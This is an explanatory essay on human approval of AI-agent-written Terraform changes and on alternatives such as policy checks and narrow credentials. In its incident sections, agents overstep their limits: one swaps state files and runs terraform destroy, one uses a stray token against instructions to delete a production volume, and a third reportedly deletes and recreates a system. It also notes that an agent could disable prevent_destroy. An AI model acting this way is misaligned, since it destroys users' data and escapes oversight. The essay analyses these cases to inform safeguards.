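# Human approval of infrastructure changes written by AI agents

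## How an infrastructure change is planned, checked, approved and applied

Infrastructure as code means describing servers, networks, databases and access rights in text files, which a software tool uses to create them at a cloud provider. HashiCorp's Terraform is one of the most widely used of these tools. Engineers keep the files in a shared repository, as they do with program code, so that the team can see who changed what and rebuild a system from the files. A mistake in these files has different consequences from a mistake in program code. It can delete a database, for example, and Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) point out in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* that an infrastructure change can open a network path, grant a permission or start up costly resources once someone applies it.

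Coding agents, which are language models that edit files, run commands and propose changes with little step-by-step direction, now write some infrastructure changes. Barrak and colleagues found traces of an agent in about one in eight infrastructure changes on GitHub, excluding those from simpler bots. In most organisations a person still has to approve a change before it reaches production, the systems that customers depend on. People disagree about how much that approval is now worth, and much of the disagreement depends on what the approver sees and whether it matches what will actually happen.

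### State and plan

A Terraform file declares what should exist, for instance one database of a certain size, and Terraform works out the steps. To do this, it keeps a record of the real resources it manages, called the state. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first reads the real resources to bring the state up to date, then compares the files with the state, then proposes the actions that would make the real resources match the files. These proposed actions are the plan. Terraform changes no real resources until it carries out the plan in a separate step, the apply.

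(A coding agent may also produce an outline of the work ahead, a work plan. That is a different object. A model writes it, and nothing ties it to what Terraform will do.)

A Terraform plan depends on the state as well as the files, as HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan* shows by planning the same small project twice. In the first run the state is empty, so Terraform proposes to create everything in the files, and the plan ends with "Plan: 4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy." After an apply and a small edit, the second run compares the files with a state that is no longer empty, and the plan ends with "Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy." Someone who runs Terraform with a missing or wrong state file can therefore get a plan full of harmless-looking additions for a system that is already running.

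The plan also depends on the command's options. With `-refresh=false`, Terraform skips reading the real resources, which HashiCorp warns may make the plan incomplete or incorrect. With `-target`, Terraform plans only for the selected resources and whatever they depend on. Someone who reads only the plan's output may not know that either option was used.

Each resource in a plan carries a symbol. The training company KodeKloud shows the usual legend in its course notes, and for a database that already exists the entries mean the following:

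| Symbol | Meaning | What becomes of an existing database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `+` | create | nothing; this is a new resource |
| `~` | update in place | it stays, with a changed setting |
| `-` | destroy | Terraform deletes it |
| `-/+` | destroy and then create replacement | Terraform deletes it and creates a new one |

The last row shows a replacement, a change that Terraform can make only by destroying a resource and creating another. The plan marks the setting responsible with the comment "forces replacement". Individual settings inside a replaced resource still carry `~`, which can mislead a reader into expecting an in-place update. The symbol at the head of the block shows what will happen to the resource as a whole.

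Another phrase, "known after apply", stands in for values that do not exist yet, such as the identifier the cloud provider will give a new server. These values are often trivial, but in HashiCorp's tutorial they include whether a new server will have a public internet address, which a security reviewer might well want to know beforehand.

Terraform's totals line counts a replacement as one addition and one destruction. "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy" could therefore mean that Terraform will wipe and recreate a production database, or that it will create a new server and remove an unrelated, disused one.

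### From pull request to apply

A change begins as an edit on a branch, a separate copy of the shared files. The author opens a pull request, which shows colleagues the diff (the lines the edit adds and removes). Opening it usually starts automated checks, such as a syntax validator, perhaps some tests, and a security scanner that looks for risky settings in the text. On HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, it also starts a plan, and the pull request links to the result, according to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*. A reviewer reads some or all of this and approves, and someone merges the branch into the shared code. The merge starts a new run with a new plan. One setting determines whether that run waits for a person to confirm it or applies the plan automatically.

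Between plan and apply, the service can check the plan against policy rules the organisation has written. HashiCorp separates mandatory rules, which stop the run when they fail, from advisory rules, which only produce a warning. Because these rules check the computed plan, they can flag deletions that a scanner cannot detect from the source files alone.

A person may therefore approve a change at two points. Merge approval accepts the new code into the shared codebase, and apply approval lets Terraform act on real infrastructure. An organisation can require either or both. Some teams apply from the open pull request and merge afterwards, so one decision covers both steps.

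At the command line, `terraform apply` computes a fresh plan, prints it and waits for someone to approve it by typing "yes". The `-auto-approve` option, documented in HashiCorp's *Command: apply*, skips this step. An engineer can also save a plan to a file and apply it later, on any machine. Terraform then executes exactly the listed actions without a prompt, because the plan is meant to have been reviewed already. HashiCorp's hosted service always waits for confirmation before applying a saved plan, and discards the plan if the state changes first.

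The saved plan gives the approver a stronger basis for a decision than the other arrangements do, but it is a little awkward to use. The file is unreadable until a second command prints it. It also holds passwords and other secrets in plain text, so HashiCorp tells users never to commit it to the repository where the review takes place.

### Why the diff and the plan disagree

A diff does not show which edits Terraform can make to a live resource. That depends on the provider, the plug-in that connects Terraform to a particular cloud, and on the cloud itself. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists the effect of changing each database setting in its reference for CloudFormation, Amazon's infrastructure-as-code tool. Adding storage causes no interruption, changing the port number causes some interruption, and changing the time zone replaces the database. Each of these is a one-line edit in the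 source file, and the line does not show which effect the edit will have.

A configuration file can also use values and resources defined in other files. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the second plan follows an edit that looks like tidying, in which a reference to a variable replaces a value in the main file. The variable's new value is in a separate file that users should never commit, so a reviewer of the pull request would not see it. The plan also hides the value, showing only "(sensitive value)". It does show that the new value forces the replacement of a resource inside a module, a package of ready-made configuration that the edited file calls. The resource in the tutorial is only a randomly generated pet name, but the same kind of edit can force the replacement of important resources.

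A post on HashiCorp's forum, *RDS PostGres instance being destroyed and Created*, describes a team's minor change to a working system. The change did not touch the database, but the plan showed Terraform destroying the database and creating it again. The only cause the poster could find was that the encryption setting had gone from false to true. A reviewer who saw only the diff would have had little reason to think about the database.

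A plan can also become outdated before the change is applied. The plan attached to a pull request is what HashiCorp calls a speculative plan, which shows the effect of a change but which Terraform cannot apply. HashiCorp warns that the final effect can differ from this plan if colleagues merge other work first or somebody alters a resource by hand in the cloud provider's console, and it tells users always to check the final plan again. The plan can change even if nobody edits the files. For example, the configuration in HashiCorp's tutorial asks for the most recent Ubuntu image for its server, so if Ubuntu publishes a new image between the two plans, the later plan can replace the server when the earlier one did not.

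If the hosted service applies successful plans immediately after a merge, the only human decision is the merge approval, and the approver bases it on a plan that will never be applied. The service creates the plan it applies after the merge, and no person has to read it. The two plans are usually identical, but this arrangement relies on that without confirming it.

### A one-line change that replaces a database

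Suppose a company keeps its orders in a database on Amazon RDS, Amazon's managed database service, and that an engineer created it years ago without disk encryption. A security scanner reports this. The rule in KICS's *DB Instance Storage Not Encrypted*, from an open-source scanner, gives the fault high severity and asks for the encryption parameter to be true. Snyk's *RDS instance is not using encrypted storage*, a commercial rule for the same fault, lists the GDPR, HIPAA and SOC 2 among the standards it relates to, so auditors may be asking as well. The company hands the finding to a coding agent, and the agent adds one line:

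```
  resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
    engine            = "postgres"
+   storage_encrypted = true
  }
```

The scanner runs again and passes, which proves that the file now satisfies the rule. Whether a database full of orders already exists was never part of the rule. The plan for this invented database would contain something like the following:

```
  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
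-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ id                = "db-ORDERS1" -> (known after apply)
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

Terraform will delete the database and then create an encrypted one with nothing in it.

AWS's *Encrypting Amazon RDS resources* states that customers can encrypt a database only when they create it, so Terraform's AWS provider replaces the database when the encryption setting changes. In the HashiCorp forum thread *Terraform attempts to destroy existing `aws_db_instance` when trying to add `storage_encrypted`*, a user who had added that setting asked why the plan would destroy the database. The reply pointed to the provider's source code, which marks the setting "ForceNew", the instruction to destroy and recreate the resource when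 the value changes. AWS's CloudFormation reference also lists the encryption setting as one that requires replacement, and warns customers that they will lose the data unless they first take a snapshot, a stored copy of the database.

Backups might save the company, but it should not count on the default settings. In *aws.rds.Instance* (2025), the company Pulumi republishes the AWS provider's description of each database setting for users of its own tool. The default retention period for automated backups is zero days, which means that the service keeps none unless a team changes the setting. Even if a team does so, another default deletes the backups as soon as the database is deleted. The forum user's file also included a setting to skip the final snapshot that Amazon can take before deleting a database.

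AWS describes a safe way to encrypt the database, which is to take a snapshot, make an encrypted copy of it, and restore a new database from the copy. A blue/green deployment, in which a second, encrypted database runs beside the old one until the team switches over, also works. Both procedures require ordered steps and a cutover, and adding a line to a file starts neither. Aqua Security, another maker of scanners, publishes instructions for fixing this fault by hand in Amazon's console. They run to 18 steps, including restoring the snapshot, pointing applications at the new address and deleting the old database. But the Terraform fix on the same page is a resource block with a single setting. An agent that copies it would produce exactly the diff above.

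Two settings could have stopped the loss, at different moments. Terraform's `prevent_destroy` takes effect during planning. If the plan would destroy a resource with this setting, Terraform stops with an error, so on a pull request the failure would appear before anyone merged. The user in the forum thread had it switched on, and got a puzzling error message but kept the database. The weakness of `prevent_destroy` is that it is set in the same file as the change. The error message suggests either disabling the setting or narrowing the plan with `-target`. A person in a hurry may disable it, and so may an agent whose task is to make the error go away.

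While deletion protection is on, AWS refuses to delete the database, whoever makes the request. AWS's *deletionProtection* notes that the setting is off by default. Turning it on does not change the plan, which still shows a replacement. The apply would start, AWS would refuse the deletion, and the run would stop with an error, leaving the orders intact. Because AWS enforces the protection, deleting the setting's line in a pull request does not turn it off until someone applies that change.

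Without either setting, only the human approvers can stop the replacement. The merge approver sees an added line that improves security and a scanner check that used to fail and now passes, and finds the replacement only by opening the plan. The apply approver, if there is one, sees the plan. A mistaken approval is also hard to undo. Reverting the pull request restores the old text, but Amazon cannot switch encryption on or off for an existing database, so the next plan would replace the database a second time.

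### Where agents enter the sequence

In that example the agent was the author of the change. Agents also run commands. HashiCorp describes them writing Terraform, opening changes, triggering runs, reading the results and trying again, with no person stepping through each round. How far this goes depends on the credentials they hold. An agent confined to branches can only propose. An agent on an engineer's laptop with the engineer's own cloud access can run `terraform apply -auto-approve`, and then neither approval takes place. HashiCorp's advice is to give each agent its own narrow identity and to send everything it writes through the same runs, rules and approvals as a person's work. (HashiCorp sells the service that hosts those runs, so this is also a sales argument. It is a sensible one all the same.)

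The third role, describing the change, is less conspicuous. An agent that opens a pull request normally writes its description too, and a model may also write the plan summary, a short account of the plan in ordinary language. For the order database, the description might read "enables encryption at rest to meet security policy". That is true, but an approver who reads it and skips the plan is relying on a description written by the same model that wrote the change.

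Finally, a model can act as an automated reviewer that comments on a change or blocks it. One company might use models in all four roles on a single change. HashiCorp says an agent may explain and validate its work but should not approve it, since an agent can produce a wrong change that passes its own checks.

HashiCorp also observes that code that used to take days now takes seconds, and that the bottleneck has moved to verification and approval. Approval therefore matters more now, though many teams had treated it as a courtesy between colleagues. For an approval to count as a check, the approver has to see the same plan that Terraform will execute, the words "must be replaced" have to appear in that plan, and a refusal has to stop the run. Existing tools can ensure all of this, but they cannot make the approver find the line, understand that it means losing the orders, and be willing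 to delay a change that otherwise looks sound. Approving without that inspection is rubber-stamping. HashiCorp counts recorded approvals among the lasting evidence that its service keeps about each run, but the record looks the same whether or not the approver read the plan.

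## The case for a person approving every production change

People who want a person to approve every production change know that a reviewer can approve one without really checking it, but they see no adequate substitute for having someone who knows the system read the plan and decide. Their argument starts with damage that nobody can undo. A team can usually roll back faulty program code, but if an apply deletes a database, restoring the old configuration file doesn't restore the data. Changes that delete nothing can also do permanent harm. If a new rule opens a store of customer files to the internet, an engineer can close it an hour later, but nobody can recall the copies that strangers made in the meantime. The check therefore has to come before the apply, and even a small chance of such a loss can justify many minutes of reading.

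The facts that make a change wrong are also often missing from the files. Terraform cannot detect that it is using the wrong state file, that a database labelled "test" now holds the finance team's figures, or that colleagues are halfway through a migration. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports an example from David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review. An AI assistant wrote valid-looking code based on wrong assumptions about the company's own system, and releasing it would have taken down the production database. An agent that can search logs and tickets may find much that the reviewer has forgotten. But a person's knowledge comes partly from other places, such as meetings and past outages, so a person can catch errors that the agent would repeat when checking its own work.

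Finally, a person has to answer for the result, because a model cannot compensate a customer or lose its job. Agunbiade (2026), in *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?*, writes that AI has not changed accountability and that the engineer is still responsible when production goes down. The person who will bear the consequences of a change should decide whether to make it.

If people approve only dangerous changes, someone or something must first sort those from the safe ones, and the sorting can go wrong. For example, the line that encrypts the order database looks like a routine improvement. Even a plan that destroys nothing can be a sign of serious trouble, as it was at DataTalks.Club.

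### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club is an online community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Its course platform ran on AWS and held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, the community's founder, Alexey Grigorev, describes how he lost the platform on the night of 26 February 2026.

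He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a second project's website to AWS. The agent advised him to keep the new project separate, but he added the site to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, thinking this would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

At about 10 p.m. he started deploying from a new computer, but the Terraform state file was still on the old one. He let the agent run the plan and then the apply, and noticed a long list of resources being created, which made no sense for a system that already existed. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he said there were about a hundred, when he had expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so the apply had begun before he registered the number. He stopped it and asked why. The agent answered that Terraform had no record of any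 existing resources. By then AWS had created some duplicates.

Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he says he also told it to leave production alone and to show him the list first. While it worked, he fetched an archive of his Terraform folder, including the state file, from the old computer and pointed the agent to it for comparison. He did not notice that the agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state with the archived one, which described the course platform.

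The agent then proposed running `terraform destroy`, saying that Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev writes that this "looked logical", and he let it run. The command, which deletes everything in Terraform's state, removed the database, the private network, the application cluster and the load balancers. He found out when he checked the course site and it was down.

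The automated snapshots disappeared with the database. Around midnight he upgraded his AWS support contract, which added about 10% to his bill. AWS found a snapshot that he could not see in his console and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself. He has also turned on deletion protection, moved the state to shared storage and set up backups that Terraform does not manage.

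Grigorev blames the missing review. He had treated planning, applying and destroying as tasks to delegate, which he says removed the last safety layer. Agunbiade similarly argues that nothing in the workflow forced a stop between a bad assumption and a deletion. He recommends attaching plans to pull requests and requiring a reviewed code change before anyone destroys anything. His employer, Gruntwork, sells a product that enforces this. The way Terraform works supports their argument. `terraform destroy` normally prints a plan of everything it will delete, which would have included the database, and waits for a "yes". In his timeline, Grigorev attributes the damage to an auto-approve command, which skips the wait.

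But the person present, Grigorev, was well qualified, since he teaches Terraform. He told Rootly that he saw the agent run the destroy command and did not stop it, and that he did not know the state had been swapped. Someone so sure that only duplicates were left might have typed "yes" without reading the list.

The details of the night favour the first reading, though not conclusively. Grigorev stopped the agent when a number in Terraform's output differed from the one he expected. He let it continue when it gave a plausible reason for a command without listing what the command would destroy. In neither of his accounts does he read a plan for the destruction and miss the database. This supports approval based on the computed plan, but gives little support to approval based on an agent's explanation. It also counts against reviewing only destructive changes, since the plan that alarmed him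 consisted of creations. Still, this is one incident, told by the man responsible for it, and the agent had given him the better advice at the outset. Nobody can know what he would have done if prompted for approval at eleven at night.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. The volume held both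 the production data and the backups. Railway's programming interface required no confirmation and the deletion took nine seconds, so nobody had a chance to approve it.

Crane had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. He wrote his account before he knew whether Railway could recover any of the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the customer has all its data back.

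Crane had created the token to manage domain names. He says Railway did not warn that it could also delete production volumes and offered no narrower token. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the easiest route through the product led to one with more access than the work required. He also concedes that deletions through the API took effect immediately, while customers had 48 hours to undo deletions made in the dashboard. Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both.

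According to Crane, the agent deleted the data despite written instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked. A rule that a colleague must approve every pull request would not have saved the data either, because the agent never opened one. A company that wants a person to approve every production change must therefore ensure that no credential the agent can reach allows changes to production without that approval. Crane asks for something close to this, a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for instance by text message or email. Railway's remedy is instead a 48-hour delay, which protects the data even when no person is watching at the moment of deletion.

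### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon's incidents often come up in this debate, but the company disputes much of the reporting. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one region. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes without oversight, and that it caused a 13-hour outage when it tried to delete and recreate a system. The agent reportedly had an operator's permissions, and no rule required a second person to review its changes.

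Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured role that could have led to the same result with any tool or by hand. It said that no customer had inquired about the interruption, and denied the newspaper's report of a second outage. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon says it has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

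In the second episode, Amazon's shopping site failed several times in early March 2026, once for nearly six hours. The Financial Times report *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes a briefing note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, said junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting. She also cites CNBC's report that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

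Amazon called the reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the company also told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. Treadwell may have proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, but no public source confirms or rules this out, so it would be wrong to cite senior sign-off as Amazon's policy. The peer review rule is better established because Amazon announced it. It shows what an experienced operator chose to add after an incident, but not whether the addition works.

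The one incident in which Amazon acknowledges that an AI tool was involved complicates the argument from human knowledge. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer stood between the tool and the system, but got the crucial information from the tool. An approver who asks an agent whether its change is safe depends on the agent in much the same way. Nolan also quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer who says that people rely on AI so much that they stop reviewing code altogether, though that is one employee's impression of a very large company.

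### What approval does besides finding errors

Supporters of approval would keep it even if reviewers found few mistakes. One reason is separation of duties, the principle that nobody should control a sensitive process from beginning to end. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) explains that a second person can catch errors, and that fraud becomes harder because two people would have to collude to hide it.

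Agents make it harder to keep the duties of writing and approving a change separate. If an engineer tells an agent to open a network path and then approves the agent's pull request, the record shows different names for the author and the approver, but the same person directed the change and approved it. To keep the duties separate, the company has to treat the engineer as the author and find somebody else to approve the change.

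Approval also produces evidence for auditors and investigators. An auditor cannot watch a year of changes, so they take a sample and check that each one was approved. The card payment policy of Stanford UIT, the university's IT department, requires documented approval by authorised parties for every sampled change. Investigators can also use the record to find out who approved a change and ask that person why.

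Review also spreads knowledge. When Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013, developers and managers named finding defects as the main motive. They found that reviews caught fewer defects than people expected, but gave teams more shared knowledge and awareness of what colleagues were doing. This helps with infrastructure because a colleague who read last week's network change is better prepared to repair the network at night. If an agent writes the changes and nobody reads them, a team can end up running a system that none of its members can explain.

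Human approval also matters for responsibility, because a person can accept a risk on the company's behalf and a passed check cannot. In *Deployment Approvals*, the software company Stacc says it expects an approver to be someone other than the person making the change, who understands what is changing and accepts its risk. But the record of an approval shows only that the approver accepted the risk, not that they understood the change.

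### What the audit rules and the law require

The clearest requirement is in PCI DSS, the payment card standard, which binds businesses that handle card data. Its rule on changes to production systems, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, requires "Documented change approval by authorized parties", along with a description of the change, its security impact, tests, and a way back to a secure state if something fails. Rule 6.5.4 separates roles so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". Very small teams, in which one person has several roles, may use other controls that provide accountability, such as a separate account for each role.

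These rules apply to infrastructure changes. The introduction to Requirement 6, which WithPCI also reproduces, extends the requirement to all system components. It also includes repositories of system configurations in an assessment if they can affect the security of card data. A Terraform repository for a shop's payment system is therefore covered, but one for an internal tool with no connection to card data generally is not.

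SOC 2 is an auditor's report on how a service company controls its systems, and business customers often ask for one before they buy. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, publishes the criteria the auditor uses. Kirkpatrick (2019), in *SOC 2 Academy*, quotes criterion CC8.1, under which a company "tests, approves, and implements changes to infrastructure, data, software, and procedures".

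The "points of focus" give more detailed guidance on meeting a criterion, but they do not bind a company in the way the criterion does. Cloudaware's *CC8.1-8 Approves System Changes* lists one that describes a process for approving system changes before implementation. The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but did not change the criteria (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). In *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the audit firm Wolf & Company interprets the revision to mean that nobody should approve or test their own work.

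None of this wording requires the approver to read a Terraform plan or explicitly says that a person must give every approval, although the payment card guidance about two people colluding plainly refers to people. A company might argue that an authorised person can approve a class of routine changes in advance, and its auditor would have to judge whether that is enough. The company can avoid that argument by having a person approve every change.

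The European Union's AI Act offers the weakest support of the three. Article 14 requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself.

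The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and utilities such as electricity. A coding agent with a safety function at a grid operator could therefore fall under Article 14. An agent that maintains an online shop's servers ordinarily would not, since writing Terraform does not by itself make an agent high-risk. Where the article applies, it requires effective human oversight but not approval of each action. Its only rule about confirming individual results covers remote biometric identification, where two people must generally verify a match before anyone acts on it.

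### Responsibility without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish is a well-known critic of the argument from responsibility. In a 2019 paper she introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human operator who had limited control over an automated system. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. One of her cases is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. Pilots who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to take over, and they received much of the blame.

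An approver of infrastructure changes can be in a similar position. The engineer did not write the change, may not know the service it affects, and may have a manager who wants it deployed quickly. If the change deletes a database, that engineer's name is on the approval. Amazon's first explanation of the Cost Explorer failure, "user error", partly fits this pattern, since the agent reportedly had an operator's permissions and nobody had to check its work. In its more balanced statement about the shopping site, Amazon attributes the incident to a user error but adds that its own systems let the error have a broader impact than it should have had.

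Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, takes the criticism further in a 2022 article on governments' use of algorithms. He examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found evidence suggesting that people are mostly unable to provide it. He also found that promising oversight makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed tools and shift the blame to front-line staff. Green was writing about decisions on citizens, such as risk scores in courts, so his findings apply to cloud infrastructure only by analogy. But a company may similarly use human approval of every change to justify giving agents wide production access that it would otherwise have thought too dangerous.

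Supporters can answer that an approver has advantages that the pilots of flight 447 lacked. The approver can put off deciding until they have read the plan, and refusing it usually causes no more than a delay. The company can also give the approver real control by providing the exact plan that Terraform will execute, enough time to review it, knowledge of the service, and the right to refuse without a penalty. If the company removes the approver, responsibility moves to whoever set the agent's permissions and wrote the automated checks, perhaps months earlier and without this particular change in mind.

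This answer works well for someone in Grigorev's position, who chose the shared setup and the mode without prompts, could have stopped the command, and calls the incident his own fault. It works much less well for an employee who inherits such settings from another team and gets a queue of plans to approve. The duty is fair to that employee only if the company also supplies the time and authority to carry it out. Green's proposal is stricter and would require an institution to produce evidence that people can do the overseeing before it relies on them. The case for universal approval includes good reasons for wanting a capable person to decide, but it depends on the person who reads the plan noticing what is wrong with it.

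## The case for replacing routine approval with enforced rules and automated review

Critics of routine approval argue that a reviewer who approves almost everything delays the work and leaves the company believing that somebody has checked it. They would put the effort into controls that do not depend on a reviewer's attention: rules that block forbidden plans, narrow credentials, deletion protection, rollouts that begin with a small part of the system, backups that someone has tried restoring, and automated reviewers. Their argument has three premises: most approvals involve little inspection, a team can anticipate the serious harms and write rules against them, and a company can make recovery easy.

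In the common form of this view, people approve the rules, and a plan that satisfies those rules goes ahead without a person reading it. In the strong form, no person approves anything between the agent's edit and production.

Kief Morris, an infrastructure specialist at the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues for the common form. In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) distinguishes people "in the loop", who inspect what an agent produces, from people "on the loop", who maintain the specifications, tests and guidance it works under. If an agent writes a bad change, someone in the loop corrects the change itself, while someone on the loop corrects whatever let the agent produce it. In *Humans on the Loop*, on his site Infrastructure as Code, he writes that the value of infrastructure professionals will be in "designing the loop" rather than being part of it.

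Morris also partly supports the strong form. He expects agents to recommend improvements to their own tests and guidance, and thinks teams might eventually automatically apply recommendations that receive certain scores. For standard, frequent work, he suspects this will look a lot like having no people in the loop.

The UK's Ministry of Justice is trying the common form of automated review on its cloud platform. Its *OPA Auto Approve* describes a service that checks the Terraform plan for each pull request against written rules, so that it can approve pull requests automatically. The ministry calls the service a work in progress and hopes it "will reduce the time spent on reviews".

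### How much inspection an approval involves

Much of the evidence for the claim that approvals involve little inspection is about change advisory boards, which are committees that approve other teams' changes. *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* describes meetings that go through a week's changes by asking the same one or two questions about each, such as whether it will cause downtime. Yates, a consultant, wrote it for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software.

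Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), found that boards had approved over 90% of the major changes it reviewed from 2019, and that some firms' boards had never rejected one, according to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021). But Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that only 3.8% of major changes led to an incident. A board that rejected every change that would cause an incident, and no others, would still have approved about 96%, so a high approval rate does not prove careless reading. A board that never rejects anything can still help by getting changes amended or rescheduled. The FCA similarly suggested that boards might be performing "flight control" more than assurance, as Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change* reports.

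### DORA's surveys of change approval

Critics of approval boards often cite DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group that has been part of Google Cloud since 2018. DORA surveys technology workers about their organisations' practices and about four measures of software delivery: how often they deploy, how long a change takes to reach production, how quickly they restore service after a failure, and what share of changes fail. By 2019 DORA had data from over 31,000 professionals, according to the abstract of that year's report by Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle.

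The book *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, uses the surveys from 2014 to 2017 to compare four approaches to approval. *Chapter 7*, a set of study notes on the book, summarises the results:

| Approval of production changes | Relation to delivery performance |
| --- | --- |
| An outside body approves every change | lower performance |
| Only high-risk changes need approval | no significant correlation |
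| Colleagues review changes | higher performance |
| No approval process | higher performance |

Organisations that required outside approval deployed less often, delivered changes more slowly and took longer to restore service. Outside approval was not correlated with the share of changes that failed. In a passage that Yates quotes, the book calls outside approval "worse than having no change approval process at all".

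DORA's *State of DevOps 2019* (2019) found that respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if their organisation required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes. It again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures. Its explanation is that slow approval leads teams to release larger batches less often, and that larger batches are riskier.

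These findings concern approval by outsiders, whereas DORA recommends approval by colleagues. In one approach it suggests, another team member approves every change during code review, and automated checks impose further limits. For example, a check can block a change that would raise storage costs above a threshold, even if a colleague has approved it. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* also recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes. DORA's recommendations therefore do not extend to abolishing peer approval. The last row of the table gives the strong form some support, but organisations with no approval process may be smaller or have less to lose.

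Even for outside boards, the surveys cannot show that approval is useless. They compare organisations at one moment, so they cannot separate the effects of approval from its causes. DORA observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals. This could hide a benefit of approval, because the organisations with the most failures would also have the most approval. Two of the four measures also depend on speed, so waiting for a board lowers an organisation's score whether or not the board catches anything. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and says its sample is probably limited to organisations familiar with DevOps, the approach to building and running software that DORA studies.

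The failure measure is also coarse. DORA's 2019 scale has six bands, and the best one covers every failure rate from 0% to 15%. The FCA's rates, 1.6% for all changes and 3.8% for major ones, are both in that band, so a board could halve the failures at one of those firms without changing the firm's band. The measure also counts a deleted database and a ten-minute outage as one failure each. This is a serious gap for infrastructure, because supporters of approval mainly want to prevent rare, severe losses.

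Evidence from outside DORA suggests that sending every change to a committee is a poor use of time, but it is weak evidence against having a knowledgeable colleague read a Terraform plan. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a survey in which sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability or the failure rate. Effective change management did correlate strongly with better availability, though respondents may call their process effective partly because their systems stay up. The FCA likewise found that firms with strong governance and risk management made more successful changes.

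### What DORA's recent reports add about AI

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), which draws on nearly 5,000 survey responses, estimates that AI adoption increases the number of changes that reach production but also instability, meaning failed deployments and unplanned ones made to repair incidents. About 30% of respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code. In the foreword, Kim argues that when AI speeds up development, the people who control the process have to speed up too, with faster feedback.

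DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) calls the time developers spend reviewing generated code a "verification tax" and says companies must scale testing and change approval with the volume of code. In one of its examples, an assistant helps a developer write code faster, but the code then piles up before a manual security review. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, discussed its 2025 research in a talk, *AI is an Amplifier* (2026). The organisers' description of the talk says engineering leaders must "evolve beyond bottlenecks like code reviews".

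This is a change of emphasis from 2019, when DORA offered peer review as the remedy for slow approval boards. But a queue for review shows only that review delays changes, and doesn't show how many problems reviewers catch. The rise in instability is also ambiguous, because critics of review can take it as a sign that existing reviews miss too much, while supporters can take it as a reason to review AI-written changes more carefully.

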